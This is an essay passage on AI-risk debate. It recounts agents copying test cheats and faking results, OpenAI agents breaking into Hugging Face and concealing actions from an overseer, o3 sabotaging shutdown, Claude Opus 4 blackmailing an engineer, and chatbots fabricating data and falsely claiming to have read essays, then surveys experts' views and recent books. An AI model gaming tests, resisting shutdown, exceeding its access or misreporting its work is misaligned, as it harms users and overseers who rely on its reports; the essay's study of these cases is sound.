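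Vaid considers two explanations, neither of which involves malice. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing the label matters so much. Or they may learn a working method from a teammate's cheat, which would explain why they copied rejected ones. Vaid also looked inside a small open model for a pattern associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pattern scored 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without a label. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this adds little support for the permission explanation.

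Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a capable model does not necessarily cheat in this set-up. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

### Goals pursued too far

Writers who warn of catastrophe see these as cases of systems pursuing a goal further than anyone intended. The AI publication Transformer called the Hugging Face attack "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", and pointed out that the test was not designed to find out whether the models would scheme. Two-thirds of the sampled agents sought login details or computing resources, which are useful for almost any task, so this is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Another example is a 2025 test in which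 OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

Zador and LeCun expected machines to lack a drive to dominate, and the reported motives include nothing like one, but that did not protect Hugging Face. LeCun also thought only stupid engineers would leave out safeguards. OpenAI's engineers are not stupid, yet they ran persistent agents for days on tasks that were sometimes impossible, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They also responded to the failure as LeCun predicted, by pausing some training and changing how they reward and monitor their models.

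### Playing a part

Mitchell's July 2025 column for *Science*, *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, gives a more deflationary account. It begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website. Claude returned perfectly formatted data that it had made up, and apologised profusely when he asked why. In Mitchell's second example, a writer asked ChatGPT which of her pieces to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised them all, and when she asked whether it had really read them, it assured her that it had read every word.

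Mitchell attributes such behaviour to role-play and the incentives in training, rather than to a plan to deceive anyone. A language model learns from human writing to continue a conversation as a certain kind of speaker would. A helpful assistant who has received some essays would normally have read them, so the model says that it has. When the user objects, an apology usually follows, and it needn't express regret. Later training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like confidence and praise.

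Mitchell's post introducing the column is titled *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*. The best-known blackmail case of that year took place in a test by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. The emails supplied all the material for a thriller, and the model had been trained on many thrillers, so the threats may have been imitation of fiction even though they look like self-preservation.

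The column came out a year before the Hugging Face attack, but role-play could explain some of what happened in 2026. Astra's notes about not being subservient resemble the prompts people write to make chatbots ignore their rules. The agents at Hugging Face called themselves a "collective", and one asked another whether it accepted "permadeath", a word from video games. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is consistent with models playing whatever role their surroundings suggest, although the software contains other controls that may account for some of the drop.

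Role-play is less convincing as an explanation of the whole attack. The agents persisted for days, tested ideas about the scorer and changed their approach when something failed. A model may do all this because it is playing a determined hacker, but it has still broken in.

The two accounts differ in tone, but neither requires malice, and both blame training that rewards the wrong thing. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, makes the same point about the Hugging Face agents, saying that when a scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the cheating becomes more likely. The accounts imply different behavior when the situation changes. If a model is playing a part, a new prompt should give it a different one, but if it has a goal of its own, it should keep pursuing that goal.

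### From a broken rule to a lasting aim

An agent that cheats on a test may have no goal beyond the test. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the habit mostly did not carry over beyond the conversation.

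The treacherous turn also requires a machine to hide its aims from people. At Hugging Face, the agents were very keen to hide their cheating, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small and obvious tests. In a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to deceive the scorer. The notes GPT-5.6 Sol left itself are more worrying, because it was concealing things from the person overseeing it.

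The agents also did not come close to having the power to cause a catastrophe. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face initially disclosed that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but people shut them out once they noticed. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, although an internal team had seen signs of unauthorised messages in late May.

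The evidence about motive is unreliable. A model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of what it does. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the agents' point of view. The problem may get worse, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

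Researchers could get better evidence by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour persists. The warning authors' reading would gain support if a model pursued the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks and in fresh conversations, with nothing in the prompt to suggest it, or if it behaved well only when there were signs that people were watching. Resistance to being replaced would also be stronger evidence if it appeared in an ordinary setting with no affair to exploit. Mitchell's reading would gain support if such behaviour disappeared when researchers removed the dramatic cues, or if rewarding models for honestly reporting broken tasks stopped the cheating on new kinds of task as well.

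According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to investigate their most serious incidents in this way, and to find out what "motives" were involved and how training produced them. That was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators also couldn't question the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

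## Authors who changed their verdicts after ChatGPT, and authors who did not

ChatGPT gave everyone in this debate much the same new evidence at the same time. Some well-known sceptics became alarmed within months, while others kept making the same claims as before. Their positions are easier to compare if we separate each person's views on what machines could do, how soon machines would match people, what kind of harm to expect, and what governments should do.

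Between 2016 and 2024, Kaplan came to accept that artificial general intelligence had more or less arrived, but he still dismissed existential risk, now on the grounds that machines have no goals of their own.

### Hofstadter's two fears

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind attracted the most attention. Mitchell's 2019 book opens with the 2014 meeting where Hofstadter told Google engineers that he was terrified. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Hofstadter told the engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

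Music upset Hofstadter more. A program called EMI, by the composer David Cope, wrote pieces in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter had a pianist play one of them and a little-known Chopin mazurka at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the school's theory and composition teachers thought the program's piece was the real Chopin.

Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter was afraid that a "bag of tricks" could produce the things he most valued in people, and that the human spirit would turn out to be shallow. She did not think he was afraid of machines becoming too clever or hostile. His fear could come true even if no machine ever hurt anyone. But in 2014 he also worried that Kurzweil might be right and that machines would soon outstrip people, though at the time he strongly doubted Kurzweil's premise.

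In public he sounded much less worried. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because the program had no idea that it had no idea.

A year later Hofstadter gave a podcast interview, and *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) includes a transcript. He had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now part of him thought people would be eclipsed in five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. He said he thought about it every day and it depressed him. When the interviewer asked what had frightened clever people in a similar way before, he answered "Fire" and added that we may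 already have set the forest alight.

He said it was unclear whether the machines would destroy us, though "certainly conceivable". If they didn't, he expected them to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, and he spoke of handing the baton to our successors. So he was uncertain about existential risk in the narrow sense of extinction, but he seems to have thought it likely and close in the broad sense, which includes losing control of the future for good. He also said that such a handover might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years.

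Hofstadter had changed his mind because AI had progressed so quickly, from chess to Go to translation to poetry, and because of how language models are designed. He had built his theory of the self around loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back into itself. In a language model, signals pass through the layers only from input to output, and he would never have expected such a design to produce deep thinking.

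This second surprise rests partly on a misunderstanding. Readers who discussed the transcript pointed out that a chatbot adds each word it writes to its input and runs the network again, which is a loop. One compared it to writing down your thoughts and rereading them. So Hofstadter's theory may still hold in some form. But he had also expected full human intelligence to require a machine with a design about as complex as a brain's, and language models make that harder to believe.

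Neither surprise was about the goals machines will have. Hofstadter had been calm only because the machines were weak, and he lost that calm when he stopped believing they would stay weak. He did not argue that a machine would seek power or that its makers would give it the wrong goal. He did not start trusting the machines, either. In July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as reliable authorities about a world they have never experienced. His distrust of GPT-4 was consistent with his alarm, which was about its successors.

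### Mitchell before ChatGPT

Mitchell had listened to Hofstadter's fears for years and was looking at the same machines, so a difference in information can't explain why her verdict differed from his. In February 2021 she debated Russell on a podcast, arguing against the motion that the pursuit of true AI is a major threat to humanity's existence. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, recorded the motion in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

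Two months later she explained her view at length to Harris (2021), a podcast host who was worried himself, in the interview *Existential risk from AI*. She repeated that a machine would absorb values by growing up in human society, and bet that none could reach human intelligence any other way. Harris suggested that a machine might still find a solution that was creative in a dangerous way. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument and gave an example. Bitcoin's inventors wanted to free money from central control, and she doubted that they had foreseen how much the computing it requires would harm the environment.

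She thought that machines could already do this kind of damage without being intelligent, and that giving such machines autonomy was a much greater threat than superintelligence. When Harris asked about a superintelligence that people had raised badly, she said the danger was possible but "very distant".

Mitchell also told Harris what would change her mind. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, in which expert judges question it for hours. She said a pass would greatly surprise her and would "move the needle" on whether the system had some general intelligence. She named this test well before ChatGPT, which partly answers the complaint that she discounts every success. But the test measures only ability, so a machine could pass it without changing her view of machines' goals.

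### The Munk Debate

Mitchell debated the question again in Toronto on 22 June 2023, before a large audience. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

The sceptics officially won the debate because the vote moved about three points in their direction. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and 64 per cent of those votes were for the motion. Nobody knows how many people replied. Those who did may have differed from the audience in the hall, which alone could explain the three-point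 change. Von Wendt strongly supports the motion but thought the sceptics had come across well.

The two sceptics disagreed with each other. According to von Wendt's summary of the debate, Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, while LeCun expected superhuman machines but thought people would control them. Someone who decided after using GPT-4 that Mitchell was wrong about timing could have adopted LeCun's position without becoming more worried.

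The debaters explained their views more fully in interviews with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, before the event. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe, and said that nobody could solve it before inventing the machine. He said people would not build such a machine if they found they couldn't make it safe. He pointed out that engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s but gave them up as too dangerous.

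LeCun also said that existing language models, which produce text a word at a time, are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so even if someone scaled them up to human level. He didn't expect that to happen, because he thought they lacked essential components, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. The bet has a year and a half to run, but in late 2026 the leading systems are still language models and are still improving quickly. In 2019 his case rested on machines having no drive to dominate, however capable they were, but by 2023 part of it depended on language models being a dead end.

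Bengio told The Hub that he had changed his mind because more computing power and data, without any new scientific idea, had taken AI much further than he expected. He thought current systems still lacked something, which researchers might find in a few years or in decades. He would worry even if it took 20 years, given how little people had done about climate change in a longer time. He revised his estimate of the timing, and then took seriously an already well-known argument about self-preservation.

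LeCun described a similar change in his old friend Geoffrey Hinton. He said Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, realised in early 2023 that it might be more like 20, and only then began to think about the consequences.

Tegmark had been worried all along, but he changed his mind about what society would allow. His 2017 book opens with a story about a group that takes over the world with AI in secret, because he could not imagine society letting companies announce openly that they were building superhuman machines. In June 2023 he told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years, or even one. It had not arrived by June 2025, so the worried side has also made predictions that proved too early.

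### Mitchell since 2023

Mitchell told The Hub that AI systems have no agency or desires, and that the only plausible route to catastrophe was harm from "bad actors", though she did not believe in that one either. She argued that societies are resilient as well as fragile, because their many layers of institutions and technology protect them from sudden shocks. She did not make this argument in her interview with Harris, and it could hold even if machines became very capable.

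Harris had become more hopeful about policy. In 2021 she said society would not adapt to AI in time, since it had already failed to adapt to disinformation on social media, and she could not imagine laws keeping up with the technology. In 2023 she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI, and expected them to manage it as they had managed genetic engineering. These positions are compatible, because a society can fail to control disinformation and still be in no danger of extinction. But she later relied on the resilience of the same institutions she had been pessimistic about.

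Mitchell has since become somewhat less skeptical of AI's abilities. In March 2025 she discussed AI at Princeton with Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* (transcript in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*). She said it was surprising how much a model could learn from language alone, and added, "Even I've been surprised." She still thought that having a body and acting in the world mattered for intelligence, but called this an intuition for which she had no proof. She said there might be different ways to reach the same abilities, with a body offering a far more efficient one.

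This concession also weakens her hope that machines will have decent values. In 2021 she thought a machine had to grow up among people to become as intelligent as they are, and she hoped it would pick up decent values from that upbringing. If a machine can reach the same abilities another way, it may not acquire the values. She could answer that training on a vast amount of human writing is a sort of upbringing. That may be so, but then the model's values depend on what it read and how its makers trained it afterwards, which is what people who worry about misalignment have been saying.

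In September 2025 Mitchell published *Magical Thinking on AI*, a reply to columns by Thomas Friedman in the *New York Times*. Friedman had warned that superintelligence was approaching and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together, relying heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that his examples, such as systems teaching themselves new languages or pursuing hidden agendas, could be explained by the systems' training data and had already been debunked by others.

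She is right to demand such checks. A program that can use a language nobody meant to teach it is much less mysterious if its training data contained that language. But this explanation is less comforting when the behaviour is harmful, because a model that learned to deceive from human writing can still deceive someone.

In her June 2026 Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence, she grants that machines have become far more skilful, but repeats that they have no "self-generated desires or motivations". She also explains how the choice of picture affects policy. People who see AI as a tool might regulate it as they regulate cars or medical devices, while people who see an agent that could go rogue will want harsher rules, such as limits on the computing power used for training. A month after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack is hard to fit into either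 picture alone, since people had given the agents their task, and the agents then did a great deal that nobody had asked for.

### Marcus and Wooldridge on unreliable machines

Marcus changed his mind about the danger of AI, though not about the technology itself. In 2019 he and Davis thought it far too early to worry about superintelligence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

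He explained himself that month in an essay called *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He still thought that language models had little to do with general intelligence, and he did not expect machines to start improving themselves rapidly. But he argued that a machine need not be superintelligent to cause serious trouble. He was worried about mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that hundreds of millions of people use and that criminals and propagandists can use too. The letter was compatible with this view, because it warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation.

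Marcus thus treated the weakness of AI as a reason not to worry in 2019 and as a reason to worry by 2023. Both arguments can be sound, because they concern different dangers. A system that makes things up is unlikely to conquer the world but quite likely to mislead a patient. The difference by 2023 was that more people were exposed to such systems. Mitchell had made much the same point to Harris in 2021, saying that unintelligent machines with autonomy were the greater threat.

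Marcus's views on policy changed most. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI systems should have to pass a safety review before wide release, as drugs do, and in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) he urged the public to press for much stricter regulation of technology companies. He has doubted language models throughout, which makes him an unusual ally for people like Russell, who also signed the letter. They can support the same law for different reasons, since Marcus is mainly worried that current products work badly and Russell that later ones may become too capable.

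Wooldridge signed neither the pause letter nor the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May 2023. This is weak evidence of his views, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons, but his own statements point the same way. In *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about*, an Elsevier interview connected with his Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, he discusses hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. He describes one idea of making two models compete, with one writing and the other criticising until they agree on the facts.

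By February 2026 Wooldridge sounded more alarmed, and warned of a Hindenburg-style disaster. The *Hindenburg* was a German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Thirty-six people died, and the public lost its trust in airships. Wooldridge fears that companies under commercial pressure will release AI before they understand its flaws, and that one spectacular failure could destroy public trust in AI. Russell had made a similar point about Chernobyl and nuclear power. Such an accident would kill some people and ruin an industry, but it would not cause human extinction. If anything, an industry that collapsed this way would be less likely to build a superintelligence.

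In May 2026 Wooldridge told the *Guardian* that a robot takeover was not among his "top five" worries. His 2020 book had already separated imagined dangers from likely ones, so he has become more urgent about a kind of danger he already believed in. A ranking gives the order of someone's worries but not their size, so a person could put takeover sixth and still think it deserved serious research.

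### Sejnowski, Shanahan and Walsh

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski helped found the study of neural networks and wrote a popular history of it, *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018). In a 2023 passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that the arrival of chatbots was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared "that could communicate with us in an eerily human way". He asked what kind of intelligence they had. One of his suggestions was that a chatbot acts as a mirror, giving clever answers to clever questioners and foolish answers to foolish ones. That view is about ability and is compatible with almost any verdict on extinction.

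Shanahan still thinks the risk deserves attention, but his view no longer depends on anyone building a brain. In 2015 he imagined engineers choosing a reward function for something like an artificial brain. In 2023 he argued in *Nature*, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, that a chatbot is better understood as playing a role, with no agenda or survival instinct of its own. Mitchell uses the same idea to play down stories of scheming chatbots. Shanahan and his colleagues did not find it wholly reassuring, because a system that only plays the part of someone fighting for survival could do as much harm as a person who really was, if it had access to email, money or other tools.

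Walsh had less to revise because he already expected machines to match people by about 2062, and he could account for fast progress by moving that date. His 2023 book *Faking It* is largely about how machines imitate human abilities and how easily this fools people. That fits his older view that a machine like Watson has no wishes, however well it plays.

### Why the same evidence moved some and not others

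The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT provided evidence about AI's abilities, so it changed the minds of authors whose verdicts depended on those abilities. This accounts for much of the difference between authors who changed their verdicts and those who did not.

| Author | What changed | What stayed the same | Did the earlier verdict depend on AI being weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Ability, timing and kind of danger | His belief that minds are physical and that machines could in principle have them | Yes |
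| Marcus | Kind of danger and policy | His doubts about language models | Yes |
| Kaplan | Ability and timing | His dismissal of existential risk | Mostly in 2016, no longer by 2024 |
| Mitchell | Ability, a little; more hope for regulation | Her view that machines have no desires | Partly |
| Wooldridge | Urgency about accidents | His view that a takeover is implausible | Partly |
| Tegmark | His expectations of companies and governments | His view of the danger | No |

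Kaplan doesn't fit well in either group. His 2016 answer depended mostly on machines being narrow, and when he decided they no longer were, he kept the verdict and gave a different reason for it. This is common and not always a fault, since the second reason may be better than the first. But anyone who reaches the same conclusion from opposite premises should expect readers to ask whether the conclusion depended on the premises at all.

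Hofstadter and Mitchell also reacted differently partly because they disagreed about what fluent language is evidence of. Hofstadter had thought for decades that only a real mind could use language flexibly, so when he saw a machine do it, he suspected that it might have a mind. Mitchell thinks people project a mind onto anything that talks. In her conversation with Narayanan and the Princeton audience, she recalled ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot whose users felt that it understood them. The same conversation with GPT-4 would therefore alarm him and make her more careful. Neither can settle the matter by talking to the machine for longer, which is one reason to prefer tests like the open mathematical problems, where a fluent wrong answer gets no credit.

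The sceptics who changed their minds provide some evidence that the danger is real, but probably not much. This applies even to Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio, who contradicted their own earlier statements and had little obvious reason to want the new conclusion. As a made-up example, suppose that half of all sceptical experts would become frightened after ChatGPT if the danger were real, and that 40 per cent would become frightened even if it were not, because a talking machine is unsettling. Hearing of one convert should then raise a 10 per cent estimate of the danger to about 12 per cent, and hearing of one sceptic who stayed calm should bring it almost back to 10.

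The reasons these authors gave for changing their minds matter more than how many of them did. Bengio said that scale alone had taken AI further than he had thought possible, and the results of 2026 support him. Hofstadter's record also deserves some weight, because he had repeatedly underestimated machines, at chess, music and language, and was right to correct for it. But these are reasons to expect capable machines sooner. On whether such machines would have bad goals or resist correction, Bengio relied on arguments that Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had made years before, and Hofstadter offered no argument.

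## What the books of 2023 to 2026 conclude

Hofstadter, Marcus and Mitchell had all taken positions on AI before ChatGPT appeared. Later authors, writing for people who might already use a chatbot at work, disagree at least as widely.

The table below covers fifteen of these books. Each came out between January 2023 and December 2026, requires no training in AI, explains the technology or tells the story of the industry, and deals with extinction or loss of control. The table includes only one book per author or pair of authors, chosen to cover a mix of professions and verdicts. Sarah O'Connor's *We Are Not Machines*, the subject of Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), is left out because it is about the future of work.

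This section introduces six authors. Darren McKee is a Canadian policy adviser, and Christopher Summerfield is a neuroscientist at Oxford. Karen Hao, Kevin Roose and Garrison Lovely are journalists who cover the AI industry. Cory Doctorow writes novels and campaigns on technology policy.

| Author and book | Background | Year | Verdict on existential risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | Co-founder of DeepMind | 2023 | Serious | Dangerous technology gets cheap and spreads |
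| McKee, *Uncontrollable* | Policy adviser | 2023 | Serious | People may be unable to control machines cleverer than themselves |
| Kaplan, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* | Entrepreneur and computer scientist | 2024 | Unfounded | Machines have no goals of their own |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Inventor, employed by Google | 2024 | Serious, though he expects people to cope | Several new technologies could end humanity if people manage them badly |
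| Marcus, *Taming Silicon Valley* | Cognitive scientist | 2024 | Less important than other harms | Unreliable AI and careless companies already do damage |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | Computer scientists | 2024 | Less important than other harms | Faulty products hurt people now, and society can defend itself against specific threats |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | Astrophysicist and science journalist | 2025 | Unfounded | Technology leaders mistake fantasies for forecasts |
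| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | Linguist and sociologist | 2025 | Unfounded | Estimates of doom have no data behind them |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Journalist | 2025 | Less important than other harms | AI companies take labour, data and resources as empires did |
| Summerfield, *These Strange New Minds* | Neuroscientist | 2025 | Uncertain | The experts disagree profoundly |
| Walsh, *The Shortest History of AI* | Computer scientist | 2025 | Less important than other harms | Human-level AI will benefit people who learn from the past |
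| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Leaders of a research institute | 2025 | Serious, and nearly certain | Nobody can choose the goals of a machine that training has grown |
| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Novelist and activist | 2026 | Unfounded | AI is a tool, and the people who deploy it do the harm |
| Lovely, *Obsolete* | Journalist | 2026 | Serious | Competition and concentrated power cause present harms and could cause a catastrophe |
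| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | Journalist | 2026 | Uncertain | The people building AGI have fought about the danger for a decade |

Five of the fifteen books call the risk serious, but that proportion can't be generalized to all AI books. Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) would also have qualified for the table, as would Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026), which presents AI as both "a singular opportunity and an epochal threat", according to The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?*. Replacing Kaplan and Doctorow with those two would raise the count from five to seven. The table does show which positions informed people still hold and what reasons they give.

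### Suleyman on technology that spreads

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, while running Inflection, an AI company he co-founded after DeepMind. The wave is mainly AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Suleyman argues that, historically, useful inventions get cheaper and better until nearly everyone has them, whatever their inventors or rulers want. The Ottoman Empire, for example, restricted the printing press for centuries but eventually adopted it. Nuclear weapons are his main, partial exception. Only nine countries have them after eighty years, because they are expensive and hard to make and because people worked hard on treaties.

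In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the ability to control a technology, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down. He argues that AI is harder to contain than a bomb, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons, and because copying software costs almost nothing. He describes a seminar where an expert explained how cheap DNA printers had become and claimed that one person could now kill a billion people.

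A made-up calculation shows why the number of owners matters so much. Suppose that anyone with a means of mass killing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. If nine governments have it, the chance that at least one uses it that year is about 1 in 1,100. If 10,000 laboratories have it, the chance is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

even though each owner is as cautious as before. Real owners differ from one another, and defences such as vaccines can get cheaper too, so the figure is only an illustration. But it explains how Suleyman can be alarmed without imagining an especially evil user or a disobedient machine.

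His argument would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so Domingos and Hawkins don't answer it by saying that machines have no wish to harm us. Suleyman was also impatient with Bostrom's version of the danger, because he thought arguments about superintelligence and the singularity distracted from what fairly capable systems would soon do. To measure progress, he proposed a practical test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by trading online.

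Suleyman also fears the obvious way to stop 10,000 laboratories from misusing a technology, which is to watch all of them. A government able to prevent every attack would need surveillance that no free society could accept. He hopes for a narrow path between catastrophe and tyranny, and lists ten steps towards it, including safety research, audits, treaties and control of scarce supplies such as advanced chips. The chapter title "Containment Must Be Possible" states what we need, but the history he recounts suggests that containment is rarely achieved. The steps are more convincing as ways to gain time, since a ten-year delay could let people develop better defences.

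The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, was published in 2026, makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky's position. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a 100 per cent probability of doom is "ridiculously high" and that Yudkowsky is too optimistic about how much policy could do. Suleyman's history supports the second criticism, because if governments have rarely held back a useful technology, a worldwide halt would be a remarkable exception.

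### Summerfield and Mitchell on whether language models have minds

Summerfield has worked at Oxford, DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. His book is mainly about what language models are and whether they think. Mitchell's review in the TLS (2025) is a good guide both to the book and to what she now believes.

Summerfield explains that language models support an old theory in linguistics, which holds that words get their meaning from the words around them. "Bill" probably means a beak if "bird" and "beak" are nearby, and a request for payment if "plumber" and "cost" are. A model learns such patterns from enormous amounts of text and places each word on a map, where distance represents difference in meaning. Summerfield adds that someone can learn that spiders go with webs by reading about them or by seeing a spider in its web. People usually learn in both ways, but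 a model trained only on text learns only in the first.

He proposes a duck test for thinking. If something swims and quacks like a duck, we should assume it is a duck and not invent elaborate reasons why it isn't. He concludes that language models have minds, though strange ones.

Mitchell was unconvinced, because people readily see a mind in anything that talks fluently, so a good imitation will pass the test. Summerfield writes that each major model knows vastly more than any human alive, and she replies that nobody would say this of the Library of Congress. She also thinks he confuses the question of whether any machine could ever think with the question of whether today's language models do. She complains that he treats people who answer yes to the first and no to the second as though they believed that only living things can have minds.

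Whether we say a machine thinks has practical effects, for example in copyright law. Mitchell points out that a mind that reads a book and thinks about it has not infringed copyright, but a library that holds illegal copies has. The word matters less for extinction, since Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that predicts and plans well, whether or not we call that thinking. For safety, it is sensible to judge a system by its behavior. If it acts as though it is trying to avoid replacement, the people responsible for it should take precautions before they settle whether it wants anything.

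In a review dated 16 May 2025, Mitchell wrote that ChatGPT arguably has no motivations and "no survival imperatives". Six days later, Anthropic published the test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer. If she is right that such cases are role-play, a model can act out a survival imperative without having one, though its actions might still do harm.

Summerfield discusses extinction in his last section, "Are We All Doomed?" He describes a quarrel between people who fear it, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, and people who think the first two groups believe the hype. Mitchell calls the extinction scenarios "science fiction-like", but she says it is "indisputable" that language models can generate language as well as people. In 2019 she was much more doubtful about what machines could learn from text.

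### Walsh's sermon against panic

Walsh (2025), in *The Shortest History of AI*, arranges the subject around six ideas rather than strictly by date. The ideas are that machines can search through possible solutions, choose moves by anticipating an opponent's response, follow rules taken from human experts, learn from examples using networks loosely modelled on the brain, learn from rewards, and use probability to infer causes from effects. This arrangement is a mild argument against panic because it shows that sudden successes often rest on decades of work.

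The book also argues directly against panic, beginning and ending with what Australian Book Review's *A worse world* (2025) calls "a sermon" on the subject. Walsh is certain that scientists will eventually match human intelligence "in all its richness", and thinks this will be good for humanity in the end. He admits that the next couple of decades will be hard and that our children will inherit a worse world than we did, partly because of AI. The review says the challenges he recognises range from bias to the existential.

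Writing about the book in the Big Issue, Walsh says we should worry about the AI bubble bursting, the effect on jobs, and deepfakes and misinformation. He adds that our superpower "isn't actually our intelligence but our society". If he is right, a single brilliant machine is less frightening than it sounds, since no brilliant person could conquer the world alone either. But machines can also form groups, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

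Walsh returned to the danger within about a year in *God AI*, which presents both experts who doubt that we can control AI and others who expect it to transform science and medicine. According to The Point's *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), he says that people have already created superintelligent entities in the form of corporations, since Apple can make an iPhone and no human could make one from scratch. He accuses AI's promoters of overrating intelligence and neglecting power.

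The comparison with corporations is good because it shows that something can outperform every individual and still operate under law. But that depends heavily on people. A corporation's employees can resign, go on strike or talk to journalists, and its plans advance only as fast as people can meet and make decisions. A company run by machines would lack those checks. Corporations have also often pursued profit in ways that hurt people, so the comparison is not entirely reassuring about goals.

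### Roose on the people who built it

Roose is a technology columnist for the *New York Times* whose marriage Microsoft's chatbot Sydney tried to break up in 2023. His book came out in the autumn of 2026, when the world seemed to be waking up to warnings about rogue AI, according to KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026). CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) describes the book as an attempt to explain how we got here, starting in Silicon Valley.

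The book is more a history of people and their quarrels than of algorithms. According to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), it reminds readers that the billionaires behind AI have been fighting for a decade or more about whether AI could escape human control. Some of that history is on the public record. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, worried about its direction, founded Anthropic.

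The fear of extinction probably did not begin as marketing for chatbots, since Altman wrote his email in private, years before he had a product to advertise. This is some evidence against the complaint that companies talk about extinction to sell AI, though they may have found the fear useful later. A sincere fear can also be mistaken, especially among people who spend most of their time with others who share it.

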